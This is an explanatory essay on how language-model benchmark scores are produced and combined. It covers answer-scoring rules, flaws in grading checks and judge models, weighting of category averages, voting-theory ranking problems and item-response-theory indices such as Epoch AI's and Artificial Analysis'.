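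The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters only. HELM has the model write its answer, so a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote" gets no credit, even if it ranks the correct letter above the other three. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and its text. The first two methods gave closely matching results, probably because every prompt included five solved examples and the models had learned to reply with a letter.

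The prompts also differed slightly. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". Hugging Face changed the prompt and the scoring method together, so its table can't separate their effects. But in the later test by Biderman and colleagues, which kept the prompt fixed, strong models also lost points and weak models gained them when the answer's text was scored. The scoring method was therefore probably the main cause.

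Volunteers changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face later told users that it had updated every score on the leaderboard. Anyone who had copied a score before the correction would still have the old number under the same benchmark name.

### Running tests on the result

For programming tasks, the harness puts the model's code into a file or an existing project, runs a set of tests in an isolated environment, and usually gives credit only if all of them pass. The model can solve the problem in any way that produces the right behaviour. However, a test may be too strict, for instance if it requires a particular error message that isn't in the task description, or too loose, if it misses a case that the code handles wrongly. Faulty tests like these accounted for most of the score changes when Terminal-Bench's maintainers repaired their benchmark.

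Agent benchmarks often apply similar checks to a database or to the agent's final message. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 attempts at tasks that required agents to use tools. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%). Among benchmarks that mainly use fixed checks, the disagreement rate was 9.8% for τ²-Bench and 20.0% for BFCL v4. Among those that use judge models, it was 13.5% for MCP-Atlas and 30.5% for LiveMCPBench. The audit tested one agent on each benchmark, so these rates may not apply to other agents. The paper also presents its own competing benchmark.

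In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent made all the right changes and correctly answered $708, but it failed because the check required the text "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. In another task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent passed the request to a human without processing the returns. The agent got full marks because the check required the database to be unchanged.

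### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues examined every stage of scoring in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and ten models. They found 15 *failure modes*, features of a procedure that can change a model's score without a change in its ability. Two concern the questions and answer keys. The table gives the effects of nine others in percentage points. It omits the median where only one model was affected or where a median wouldn't be meaningful.

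| What changed or went wrong | Where it occurred | Largest effect | Median effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of unreadable answers | 3 benchmarks | 99.8 | – |
| Placeholder in the prompt | 4 models | 90.9 | 81.3 |
| Stop sequence | 1 model | 85.9 | – |
| Token budget | 1 model | 81 | – |
| Extraction rule | 8 models | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Credit for partly correct answers | 10 models | 70 | 33.5 |
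| Option probabilities or written answers | 8 models | 40.9 | 2.8 |
| Prompting method | 10 models | 40 | 7 |
| Temperature and related settings | 1 model | 40 | – |

The RedSage-Bench software uses a line break as its stop sequence, so generation ends at the first one. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before it gives an answer, so every response came back empty and the model scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and cut the reasoning out before extracting the answer. The score rose to 85.9%. The other nine models didn't have this problem.

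GPT-5.4's failure on SecEval was similar. The benchmark limits output to five tokens, but the hosting service requires a limit of at least 16, so the service rejected all 2,189 requests. The software saved the error messages as answers and gave them a score of 0.3% based on stray letters in the text. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. Both failures are easy to see in the saved responses, but readers can't diagnose them from a published score.

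RedSage-Bench includes three rules for extracting answers from model responses, none of them identified as official. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match, because it usually gave the right letter and then kept writing. The published median of 1.3 points is the median difference between these two rules across the ten models. Including the third rule, which searches the response for a letter, raises the median spread to about 13 points. Five models vary by less than 2 points and the other five by more than 24, so neither median describes a typical model well. The choice of rule can greatly change a model's score if it doesn't answer in the expected format, but has little effect otherwise.

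**Unreadable answers.** On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the type of weakness behind a vulnerability, the scoring software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, both of them correct. Gemma-4 therefore scores 100% under CTI-Bench's rule, which drops unreadable answers, and 0.2% if they are counted as wrong. Neither figure measures the model's knowledge well, since it scored 70.9% under a procedure that could read its answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) counts unreadable answers as wrong because they partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. That makes sense if users also need answers in the required format, but Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test formatting. Publishing the share of unreadable answers next to the score would let readers apply either rule.

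A model's score can depend on whether the software compares the probabilities of the answer options or extracts a written answer. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% with probabilities and 45.7% with written answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, so the choice of method reverses their order. For the other six models with available probabilities, the two scores differed by 0.3 to 5.2 points. Biderman and colleagues argue that written answers are closer to how people use chatbots, while probabilities can be more informative about base models and weak models that don't reliably produce a readable answer.

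**Partial credit.** Some tasks ask which group carried out a cyberattack, and CTI-Bench's lenient rule also gives credit for naming a related group. On the same 50 answers, this rule raised Llama-3.3's score from 44% to 70%. The median gain across the ten models was 14 points. The larger figures in the table, 70 and 33.5, come from comparing CTI-Bench's lenient rule with AthenaBench's strict one on different questions, which may explain part of those gaps.

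### Rankings under one harness

Berriche and colleagues then ran all ten models through a common harness that kept the questions and answer keys but standardised the other settings where possible. Nine of the ten moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, which has 100 computer security questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47. Primus-Nemotron, a cybersecurity model, fell from first to eighth, while Gemma-4 rose from eighth to second. All four specialist models lost at least three places, so a buyer using the original ranking would have thought much better of specialised training.

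On SecEval the correlation was 0.03, and on the other six benchmarks it was between 0.42 and 0.73. Some of the changes in rank came from fixing runs that had plainly failed. On CyberMetric, for example, Gemma-4 had mostly repeated a placeholder from the prompt instead of answering, and it rose five places under the common harness. The changes therefore overstate how much rankings would differ between two working procedures. The new order is also uncertain where models' scores are close. On MMLU-CS, the ten models scored between 74% and 90%, with margins of error of up to about 7.5 points.

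The common harness isn't neutral either. It requires written answers, counts unreadable ones as wrong and gives no credit for naming a related attacker. Berriche and colleagues acknowledge that other evaluators could reasonably choose differently. The main comparison runs every model at temperature 0, which may not suit them all equally. GPT-5.4, which reads and marks every answer, is also one of the ten models being compared.

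To check GPT-5.4's marking for favouritism, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the other nine models' saved answers on all but one task. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.22 points higher under its own marking than under Sonnet 4.6's, and ranked first among the nine under both. This is good evidence against a large bias, but Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4's closest rival, didn't mark its own answers, so the check can't show whether GPT-5.4 marked those fairly. Human annotators examined 120 especially difficult cases and found that GPT-5.4 had judged 113 correctly.

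### Grading by a judge model

Such high agreement is easier to reach when the judge has an answer key. For essays, advice or an agent's work there may be no single correct answer, so the judge receives a *rubric*, a set of instructions about what deserves credit. It may grade one response at a time or compare two. In the default setup of Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, the judge gives responses A and B scores from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference into a probability that B is better:

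$$P(B \text{ better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3(s_B - s_A)}}$$

If A gets 6 and B gets 8, the probability is 65%. Averaging these probabilities over many prompts gives B's win rate.

The wording of the rubric can decide the result. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) compares a standard rubric for choosing the better response with a strict one that treats any material factual error as a reason for rejection. A thorough answer with one wrong date could beat a vague but accurate one under the standard rubric but lose under the strict one.

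The choice of judge often has a larger effect. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) varied the prompt, the rating scale and the judge model, and found that the judge model caused most of the variation. Most judges were still reliable on average, with 96.5% accuracy in classifying answers as right or wrong. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) tested judges on research mathematics. Two gpt-oss judges used most of a 10-point scale, while two Qwen judges scored most solutions close to 10, so an 8 from a gpt-oss judge isn't equivalent to an 8 from a Qwen judge.

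Rankings usually change less than scores when the judge model changes. *Omni-Persona* (2026) replaced GPT-5.4-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, and most of the 11 models got lower scores. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.91 on one measure but only 0.66 on another. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a test of workplace tasks, also found that stronger judges were generally stricter. Capable judges agreed on which systems were strong and which were weak, but often disagreed about the order of those in between.

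Judges can also favour responses for reasons unrelated to quality, such as their length or whether they come first. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that both biases were weaker in stronger judges but still present. Asking the same judge several times didn't help much, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Evaluators can reduce the effect of position by having the judge compare each pair in both orders. AlpacaEval, a popular comparison benchmark, has a version that adjusts for length.

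A judge's error rate may also differ between models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that judges were more likely to accept failed attempts from more capable agents, whose failures look more convincing. One GPT-4o judge wrongly accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent. Suppose a strong agent truly succeeds on 60% of tasks and a weak one on 20%, and the judge accepts 17.9% of the strong agent's failures and 4.7% of the weak agent's. If the judge never rejects a success, the agents will score 67% and 24%, and a true gap of 40 points will appear as 43.

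Human preferences are also an imperfect standard for judges. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with people's choices between pairs of responses using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their general-purpose judges scored between 0.11 and 0.17, but the researchers scored only 0.2 when they judged 200 instructions by hand. They also warn that companies can change or withdraw commercial judges. Several benchmarks used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has been retiring, so evaluators may be unable to reproduce older scores.

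### Variation in the agent and in the judge

When an evaluator repeats a test that uses a judge model, both the agent's work and the judge's marks can change. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, MiniMax-M2.7, and the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. With that standard deviation, two runs would differ by about 6 points on average.

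Each run started from scratch. The agent attempted every task again, and the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote a new list of key points for each task before grading the attempt. A change in the score could therefore come from the agent, the rubric or the verdict, and Vaghasiya and colleagues say that their experiment can't separate these causes. If $R$ is the set of attempts from one run and $J$ stands for the random variation in judging, the variance of the score $S$ is

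$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}_R(\mathbb{E}_J[S \mid R]) + \mathbb{E}_R[\mathrm{Var}_J(S \mid R)]$$

The first term comes from the agent and the second from the judge. An evaluator can estimate the second term by repeatedly grading one saved set of attempts.

The spread is surprisingly wide even for two sources of noise. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points, and it would be lower if the agent always passed some tasks and always failed others. With only 23 runs, the excess could be chance, or something such as a temporary tool outage may have affected many tasks at once in some runs.

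Tests that regrade the same attempts suggest that judging alone usually causes less variation. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two judges each graded the same 100 attempts three times. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict on six attempts and Gemini 3 Flash on four. The LiveMCPBench judge may be less consistent because it also rewrites the rubric each time.

The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) measured both sources of variance for three models. New responses caused 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as new judgements, although it used a panel of three strong judges, which makes the marking steadier. On a web programming test in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), rerunning Claude Opus 4.7 changed its rating more than judging the same work again did, but for another model, judging again changed the rating more.

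Repeated grading reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too generous. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes rotating several judges through the responses so that each grades an equal share. Differences in strictness between the judges then cancel out in the average, but any bias they all share remains.

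## How category averages and overall scores are built

Developers often calculate an overall score by averaging the benchmarks within each category and then averaging the categories. Both steps determine how much each benchmark counts, though developers usually don't state these weights. Changing the weights can change which model ranks first, even when every benchmark score stays the same.

### A table with four categories

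*JT-Safe* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents JT-Safe-35B, a 35-billion-parameter model from the telecommunications company China Mobile. The paper compares it with DeepSeek-V3.1 and two Qwen3 models from Alibaba, one much larger than JT-Safe-35B and one of similar size.

| Model | General | Industry | Safety | Trustworthiness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 72.85 | 40.60 | 97.63 | 81.08 | 73.04 |
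| JT-Safe-35B | 71.68 | 51.95 | 97.32 | 69.80 | 72.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 77.93 | 33.50 | 93.98 | 67.32 | 68.18 |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.52 | 30.60 | 95.62 | 67.92 | 66.17 |

For JT-Safe, Feng and colleagues also give the 15 scores behind these means. Eight are general, including MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2024. The two industry scores both come from CCR-Bench, a test that China Mobile's team built. There are four safety scores, and the trustworthiness "mean" is a single score on ChineseSimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. Writing $g$, $h$, $s$ and $t$ for scores in the four categories, the overall score is

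$$S = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} g_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} h_i + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i + t\right)$$

Each general test therefore has a weight of 1/32, each safety test 1/16, each industry score 1/8, and ChineseSimpleQA 1/4. One point on ChineseSimpleQA changes the overall score as much as eight points on MMLU. This ratio follows from the number of tests in each category, and probably not from a decision that Chinese factual questions matter eight times as much as MMLU. A second trustworthiness test would have reduced it from eight to four.

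The weights also determine how much an unreported setting can affect the overall score. Qwen3-235B leads JT-Safe by 0.35 points overall. A prompt that raised JT-Safe's ChineseSimpleQA score by 1.5 points would reverse their order. On AIME 2024, JT-Safe would need to gain more than 11 points, or four of the 30 problems, to overtake Qwen3-235B.

Feng and colleagues say that Qwen3-235B ran without its reasoning mode, and they describe Qwen3-30B as optimised for working without one. They don't say which mode DeepSeek-V3.1 used, although it offers both. They also leave out the prompts for the comparison, the judge model, the number of runs, and whether they ran the rival models themselves or copied their scores. They give the number of worked examples only for tests of the base model. These omissions are not unusual, and more than half of the technical reports in Türkoğlu's sample took at least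 some rival scores from elsewhere. A competitor ranks first in the JT-Safe table.

### Other averages of the same scores

Readers can try other weights using only the published category means, if the rival models' means come from the same 15 scores as JT-Safe's. That is an assumption, because Feng and colleagues don't list the rivals' individual scores, but it is a natural reading of the table.

| What counts equally | Qwen3-235B | JT-Safe-35B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-30B |
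|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories (as published) | 73.04 | 72.69 | 68.18 | 66.17 |
| All 15 scores | 75.71 | 75.76 | 75.58 | 71.72 |
| 14 benchmarks, with CCR-Bench counted once | 78.21 | 77.46 | 78.58 | 74.65 |
| Three categories, without industry | 83.85 | 79.60 | 79.74 | 78.02 |
| 13 scores, without industry | 81.11 | 79.42 | 82.05 | 78.04 |

Three of the four models come first in at least one row. The second and third rows differ only in whether CCR-Bench's two scores count separately or as one benchmark, yet the order of the top three reverses. With all 15 scores weighted equally, the three are within 0.2 points of each other, so calling them tied would make more sense than naming a winner.

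JT-Safe's rank depends heavily on the industry category. It leads Qwen3-235B by 11.35 points there but trails it by 11.28 on ChineseSimpleQA, so the two gaps almost cancel in the published average. If the other three categories share the remaining weight equally, raising industry's weight from 25% to just over 27% puts JT-Safe first. Leaving industry out drops it to third, though by only 0.14 points in the three-category average. A company that sells to industrial customers has good reason to build an industrial test, and buyers in that market may want to give it even more weight, but for other buyers 25% is a lot for a test that one of the competitors designed.

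Qwen3-30B is last in every row, and Qwen3-235B is always first or second. A reader who distrusts the weights can still rely on these two results, though the unreported evaluation settings could affect them.

The summary of the JT-Safe report lists a 1.79% improvement over the Qwen model of similar size on "Safety and Trustworthy" benchmarks. This figure is the mean, in percentage points, of JT-Safe's leads over Qwen3-30B on safety (1.70) and trustworthiness (1.88). Averaging over the five tests instead gives 1.74, so the weighting hardly matters here. It matters when a model's leads differ in size or direction across the tests, as JT-Safe's do against Qwen3-235B.

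### Gaps near the top of the scale

An average counts a one-point difference the same anywhere on the scale. JT-Safe scores 97.32 on safety and DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 93.98, a gap of 3.34 points. Their failure rates are therefore 2.68% and 6.02%, so DeepSeek fails more than twice as often. In the general category, DeepSeek leads by 6.25 points, and the published average counts this gap as almost twice as large as the safety gap, even though the failure rates, 22.07% for DeepSeek and 28.32% for JT-Safe, differ by a factor of only 1.3.

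The better comparison depends on the consequences of a failure. If a company handles a million risky requests that resemble the tests, the safety gap means about 33,000 more failures, a difference that points measure well. The ratio is more informative for someone who wants to know how much safer one model's behaviour is than another's, but it is less reliable, because a few wrong verdicts from a judge model can change a small failure rate considerably.

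The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark points are good units for performance on the benchmark, but not necessarily for the underlying ability. A model that scores 20% on a programming benchmark has twice the score of one that scores 10%, but it isn't necessarily twice as good at programming. A model that scores zero may be close to solving the easiest task or far from it.

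### Rescaling scores before averaging

**Chance correction** allows for the fact that guessing earns points on some tests and not on others. If guessing would score $g$, and the highest possible score is $c$, the corrected score is

$$s' = \frac{s-g}{c-g}$$

Correcting for guessing lowers JT-Safe's score on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options, from 66.81% to 55.7%. Correcting MMLU and C-Eval the same way, and assuming ten options on MMLU-Pro, lowers JT-Safe's general mean from 71.68 to 68.24. The correction also widens score differences, because one raw point on a four-option test becomes 1.33 corrected points. This gives multiple-choice tests more weight relative to tests where guessing doesn't help.

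The maximum $c$ is below 100% when the answer key contains errors. *Included benchmarks* reports that Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath and rescales those scores accordingly. With a maximum of 57%, a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. The correction needs a reliable estimate of the error rate. It also assumes that models guess at random when they don't know the answer, so a model that often gives no readable answer can get a negative score.

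**Standardised scores** put tests with different spreads on the same footing. For model $i$ and test $j$,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - \bar{s}_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\bar{s}_j$ is the mean over the models and $\sigma_j$ is their standard deviation. In the JT-Safe table, the standard deviation is 8.2 points for industry and 1.5 for safety. Although both categories have a weight of 25%, industry can separate two of these models by 5.3 points overall and safety by at most 0.9. Safety has very little influence on the ranking of a model whose main selling point is safety.

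Standardising removes that imbalance. The mean standardised scores are 0.69 for Qwen3-235B, 0.37 for JT-Safe, −0.31 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and −0.75 for Qwen3-30B, which matches the published order. However, each standardised score also depends on the other models in the table. Adding one very weak model raises a test's standard deviation, which shrinks the standardised differences between the other models and so reduces the test's influence. If all the models score nearly the same on a test, standardising also magnifies differences that may be due to chance.

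### Ranks and pairwise wins

An evaluator can avoid the problem of scales by averaging each model's ranks instead of its scores. In the JT-Safe table, the mean ranks across the four categories are 1.5 for Qwen3-235B, 2.0 for JT-Safe, 3.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 3.5 for Qwen3-30B. This is the published order again, so for this table the choice of what to count matters more than the formula. But ranks discard the size of every gap. JT-Safe's 11.35-point lead over Qwen3-235B on industry and Qwen3-235B's 0.31-point lead on safety each count as one place.

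HELM uses the closely related *mean win rate*, which is how often a model beats another model on a randomly chosen task. With $m$ models and $n$ tasks, and with $r_{ik}$ as model $i$'s rank on task $k$, Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, write it as

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(r_{ik} < r_{jk})$$

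where $I$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They illustrate a problem with this rule using three models on nine tasks, and then add a fourth model, D, without changing the order of A, B and C on any task.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order with D added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

At first, A and B tie with win rates of 10/27, and C has 7/27. Adding D raises B to 19/36 and A to 16/36. (The paper prints 17/36 for A, but that appears to be a counting error and doesn't affect the order.) B now leads because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six. A developer could exploit this by also submitting a slightly weaker version of its model, which would give the stronger one extra wins.

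Comparing two models directly avoids this, because the result depends only on their own scores. A beats B if A does better on most tasks. In the same example, though, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in HELM's MMLU results when they treated the ranking on each accuracy or efficiency measure as a vote. On high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by average place on accuracy, response time and response length, and Claude 3 Opus came third. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. They found such flips in 44 of the 57 subjects and cycles in 51.

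These counts show that the problems can occur in most subjects, not that a typical ranking has them. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles across many combinations of models and metrics. One metric in their example of a cycle, average response length, is also rather trivial. The averages were 1.00, 1.17 and 2.00 bytes, yet this metric counts as much as accuracy in the vote. Tests that all measure ability should disagree less than accuracy and speed do.

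Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, shows that no rule for combining ranks removes the difficulty in general. With at least three models, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions: the combined ranking puts A above B whenever every test does; the order of A and B doesn't depend on how other models did; and no single test always determines the ranking. The theorem doesn't apply to a plain mean of scores, which uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. Adding a model never changes which of two others has the higher mean, but the ranking depends on the scales of the tests.

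Real test results don't include every possible set of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns that make a consistent ranking possible, such as *single-peakedness*. Suppose the models are ordered from smallest to largest. The smallest may rank first on speed, the largest on accuracy and one in the middle on some other metric. If each metric's ranking falls steadily on either side of its top model, majority comparisons form no cycles. The pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 (41%) of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. An evaluator can check for it before publishing a ranking.

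*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) provides several voting rules for ranking models. If different methods give the same order, as the mean, the standardised scores and the ranks do for JT-Safe's four categories, the order at least doesn't depend on the choice of method.

### Why varied tests make unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt argue that a collection of tests faces a trade-off between diversity and stability. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models:

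$$W = 1 - \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{n^2(m^3-m)}$$

$R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over the $n$ tasks, and $\bar{R}$ is the mean of those sums. $W$ is 0 if all tasks give the same order and close to 1 if their orders are unrelated. Across the four categories in the JT-Safe table, the models' rank sums are 6, 8, 12 and 14, so $W$ is 0.5.

One way to measure the stability of a benchmark that averages scores is to replace some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it has the same effect as lowering the task's weight. A search algorithm then finds the mixture of random answers that changes the overall ranking most. For benchmarks that use win rates, the algorithm instead searches for the set of weaker models that reorders the top 20% most when added.

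Among the benchmarks that average scores, diversity and instability had a correlation of 0.96. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks ranged from common sense to mathematics, had a diversity of 0.82, and the search reversed 54% of its pairs of models. GLUE, an older set of language tasks that are similar to one another, had a diversity of 0.16, and the search reversed 11% of its pairs. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, among benchmarks that use win rates, perhaps partly because the researchers had to estimate missing scores to calculate diversity.

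These are worst cases. The search could randomize up to about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly removes the task. When every task kept at least half of its correct answers, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell from 54% to 13%. Zhang and Hardt also used only the leaderboard's top 100 models, many of which probably had similar scores and would easily swap ranks whatever the tasks were.

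If all the tests rank the models in the same order, the weights don't matter, but the extra tests add little to the ranking. Otherwise, the order depends on the weights, which an evaluator can justify only by saying what the ranking is for.

### Estimating ability from different tests

An average is also misleading when models have been scored on different tests. Suppose X scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one, while Y scores 88% on the easy test and has no score on the hard one. Averaging the available scores gives X 65% and Y 88%. Dropping the hard test avoids this but discards the more informative of X's two scores.

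*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school examinations, estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to whole benchmarks for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML tests machine learning on unusual tasks, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

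| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that scores 59% on WeirdML and a model that scores 72% on ARC-AGI would both have an estimated capability of about 150, even if neither had been run on the other's benchmark. In a plain average, an increase in capability from 140 to 150 would count for 20 points on one benchmark and 47 on the other.

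The formula also treats scores near the ceiling differently. Solving it for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{\mu_{m,b}}{1-\mu_{m,b}}$$

If the slopes are the same, JT-Safe's lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 in safety is 2.5 times as large on this scale as DeepSeek's lead in the general category. However, the curve is nearly flat at high scores, so a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimate. The information curve, a standard tool mentioned in an online discussion of *A benchmark is a sensor*, shows how precisely an item measures ability at each level. For this formula, the information is proportional to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so a score of 97% gives roughly a tenth as much information as a score of 50%.

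If every item has the same slope, the formula becomes the *Rasch model*. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* explains that the total number of correct answers then contains all the information the test provides about ability. Ranking models by their totals on the same questions therefore gives the same order as ranking them with the Rasch model. The two orders can differ when items have different slopes or models take different sets of tests.

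### What Epoch AI's index assumes

Epoch AI currently reports the index for 264 models, using 59 benchmarks. It fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Every other model gets a value with a 90% interval. Adding a model or benchmark can slightly shift the values of models whose own scores haven't changed, so the index, like a rank, depends partly on which other models are included.

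*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the paper behind the index. Its first dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about 81% of the possible combinations were missing. The resulting capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons (the length of task that a model can complete) fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data. This is useful evidence that the combined number measures something beyond its own tests.

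Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Their predictions for the coding test SWE-bench Verified were too high for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low index value despite being very good in their field. The prediction errors may matter more than the index to a buyer with one particular use.

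The method handles missing tests well only if the reasons for the gaps are unrelated to the results. If developers publish mostly their good scores, the estimates will be too high. For 14 older benchmarks, the index relies on developer-reported scores. Epoch AI says that these may be selective and that it reduces the problem by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that its coverage of smaller models is less complete.

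Missing settings also remain a problem because the statistical model has no term for them. Ho and colleagues note that their external data generally mixes scaffolds on the same benchmark, so a language model's estimated capability rises if its scores mostly come from favourable scaffolds. Epoch AI's article about the paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, lists infrastructure for comparable scores among the work still to do.

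When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different hosts or levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. This keeps a faulty host from lowering a model's score, and it suits an index meant to measure the best each model can do. It also favours models that people have tested more often. If five scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will on average be 2.3 points above the mean.

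### A weighted index with declared settings

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* avoids most of these gaps by running every model on the same tests. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, has four categories, each weighted at 25%.

| Category | Test | Weight | Questions or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects | 15% | 91 |
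| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA, business workflows | 5% | 657 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf, questions about long documents | 5% | 100 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard physics problems | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 3,000 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | The same 3,000 |
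| General | HLE-Diamond, expert questions | 10% | 1,000 |

In a worked example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. The plain mean of these four scores is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0.

Equal category weights again give individual questions very unequal weights. CritPt and HLE-Diamond each count for 10% of the total, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Solving two more of the 40 CritPt problems adds half a point to a model's total. This weighting may be reasonable, since the physics problems are hard and take a lot of work to write.

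AA-Briefcase needs an extra conversion because most of its results come from comparisons between pairs of models. Artificial Analysis turns these into an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have, and then into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \min\left(1, \max\left(0, \frac{\text{Elo}-500}{2000}\right)\right)$$

A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, and every 100 points of Elo add 0.75 points to the overall index. The 2,000 in the formula acts as a hidden weight, since replacing it with 1,000 would make the same Elo gap count twice as much. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so models added later don't change the totals of earlier ones. The public Elo rating can still change, and Raschka notes that the average of the four categories may then differ slightly from the official total.

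Artificial Analysis reports most of its evaluation settings. It uses a temperature of 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value, and it sets the output limit for reasoning models to the maximum their developers allow. It also publishes its prompts and the number of repeats, and retries failed requests up to 30 times. Models are therefore compared under nearly the same settings, with some disclosed exceptions for individual models.

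The totals still need a version number because Artificial Analysis released nine versions between January and November 2026, changing tests, weights or graders. The January version replaced three tests that leading models had nearly mastered, and VentureBeat reported that top models scored 50 or below on the new scale. In August, when new judge models took over some of the grading, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that most totals moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's total rose by 2.7. Later that month, Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52, one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. That 52 can't be compared with Mistral Large 4's 26.0, which comes from a later version with different tests.

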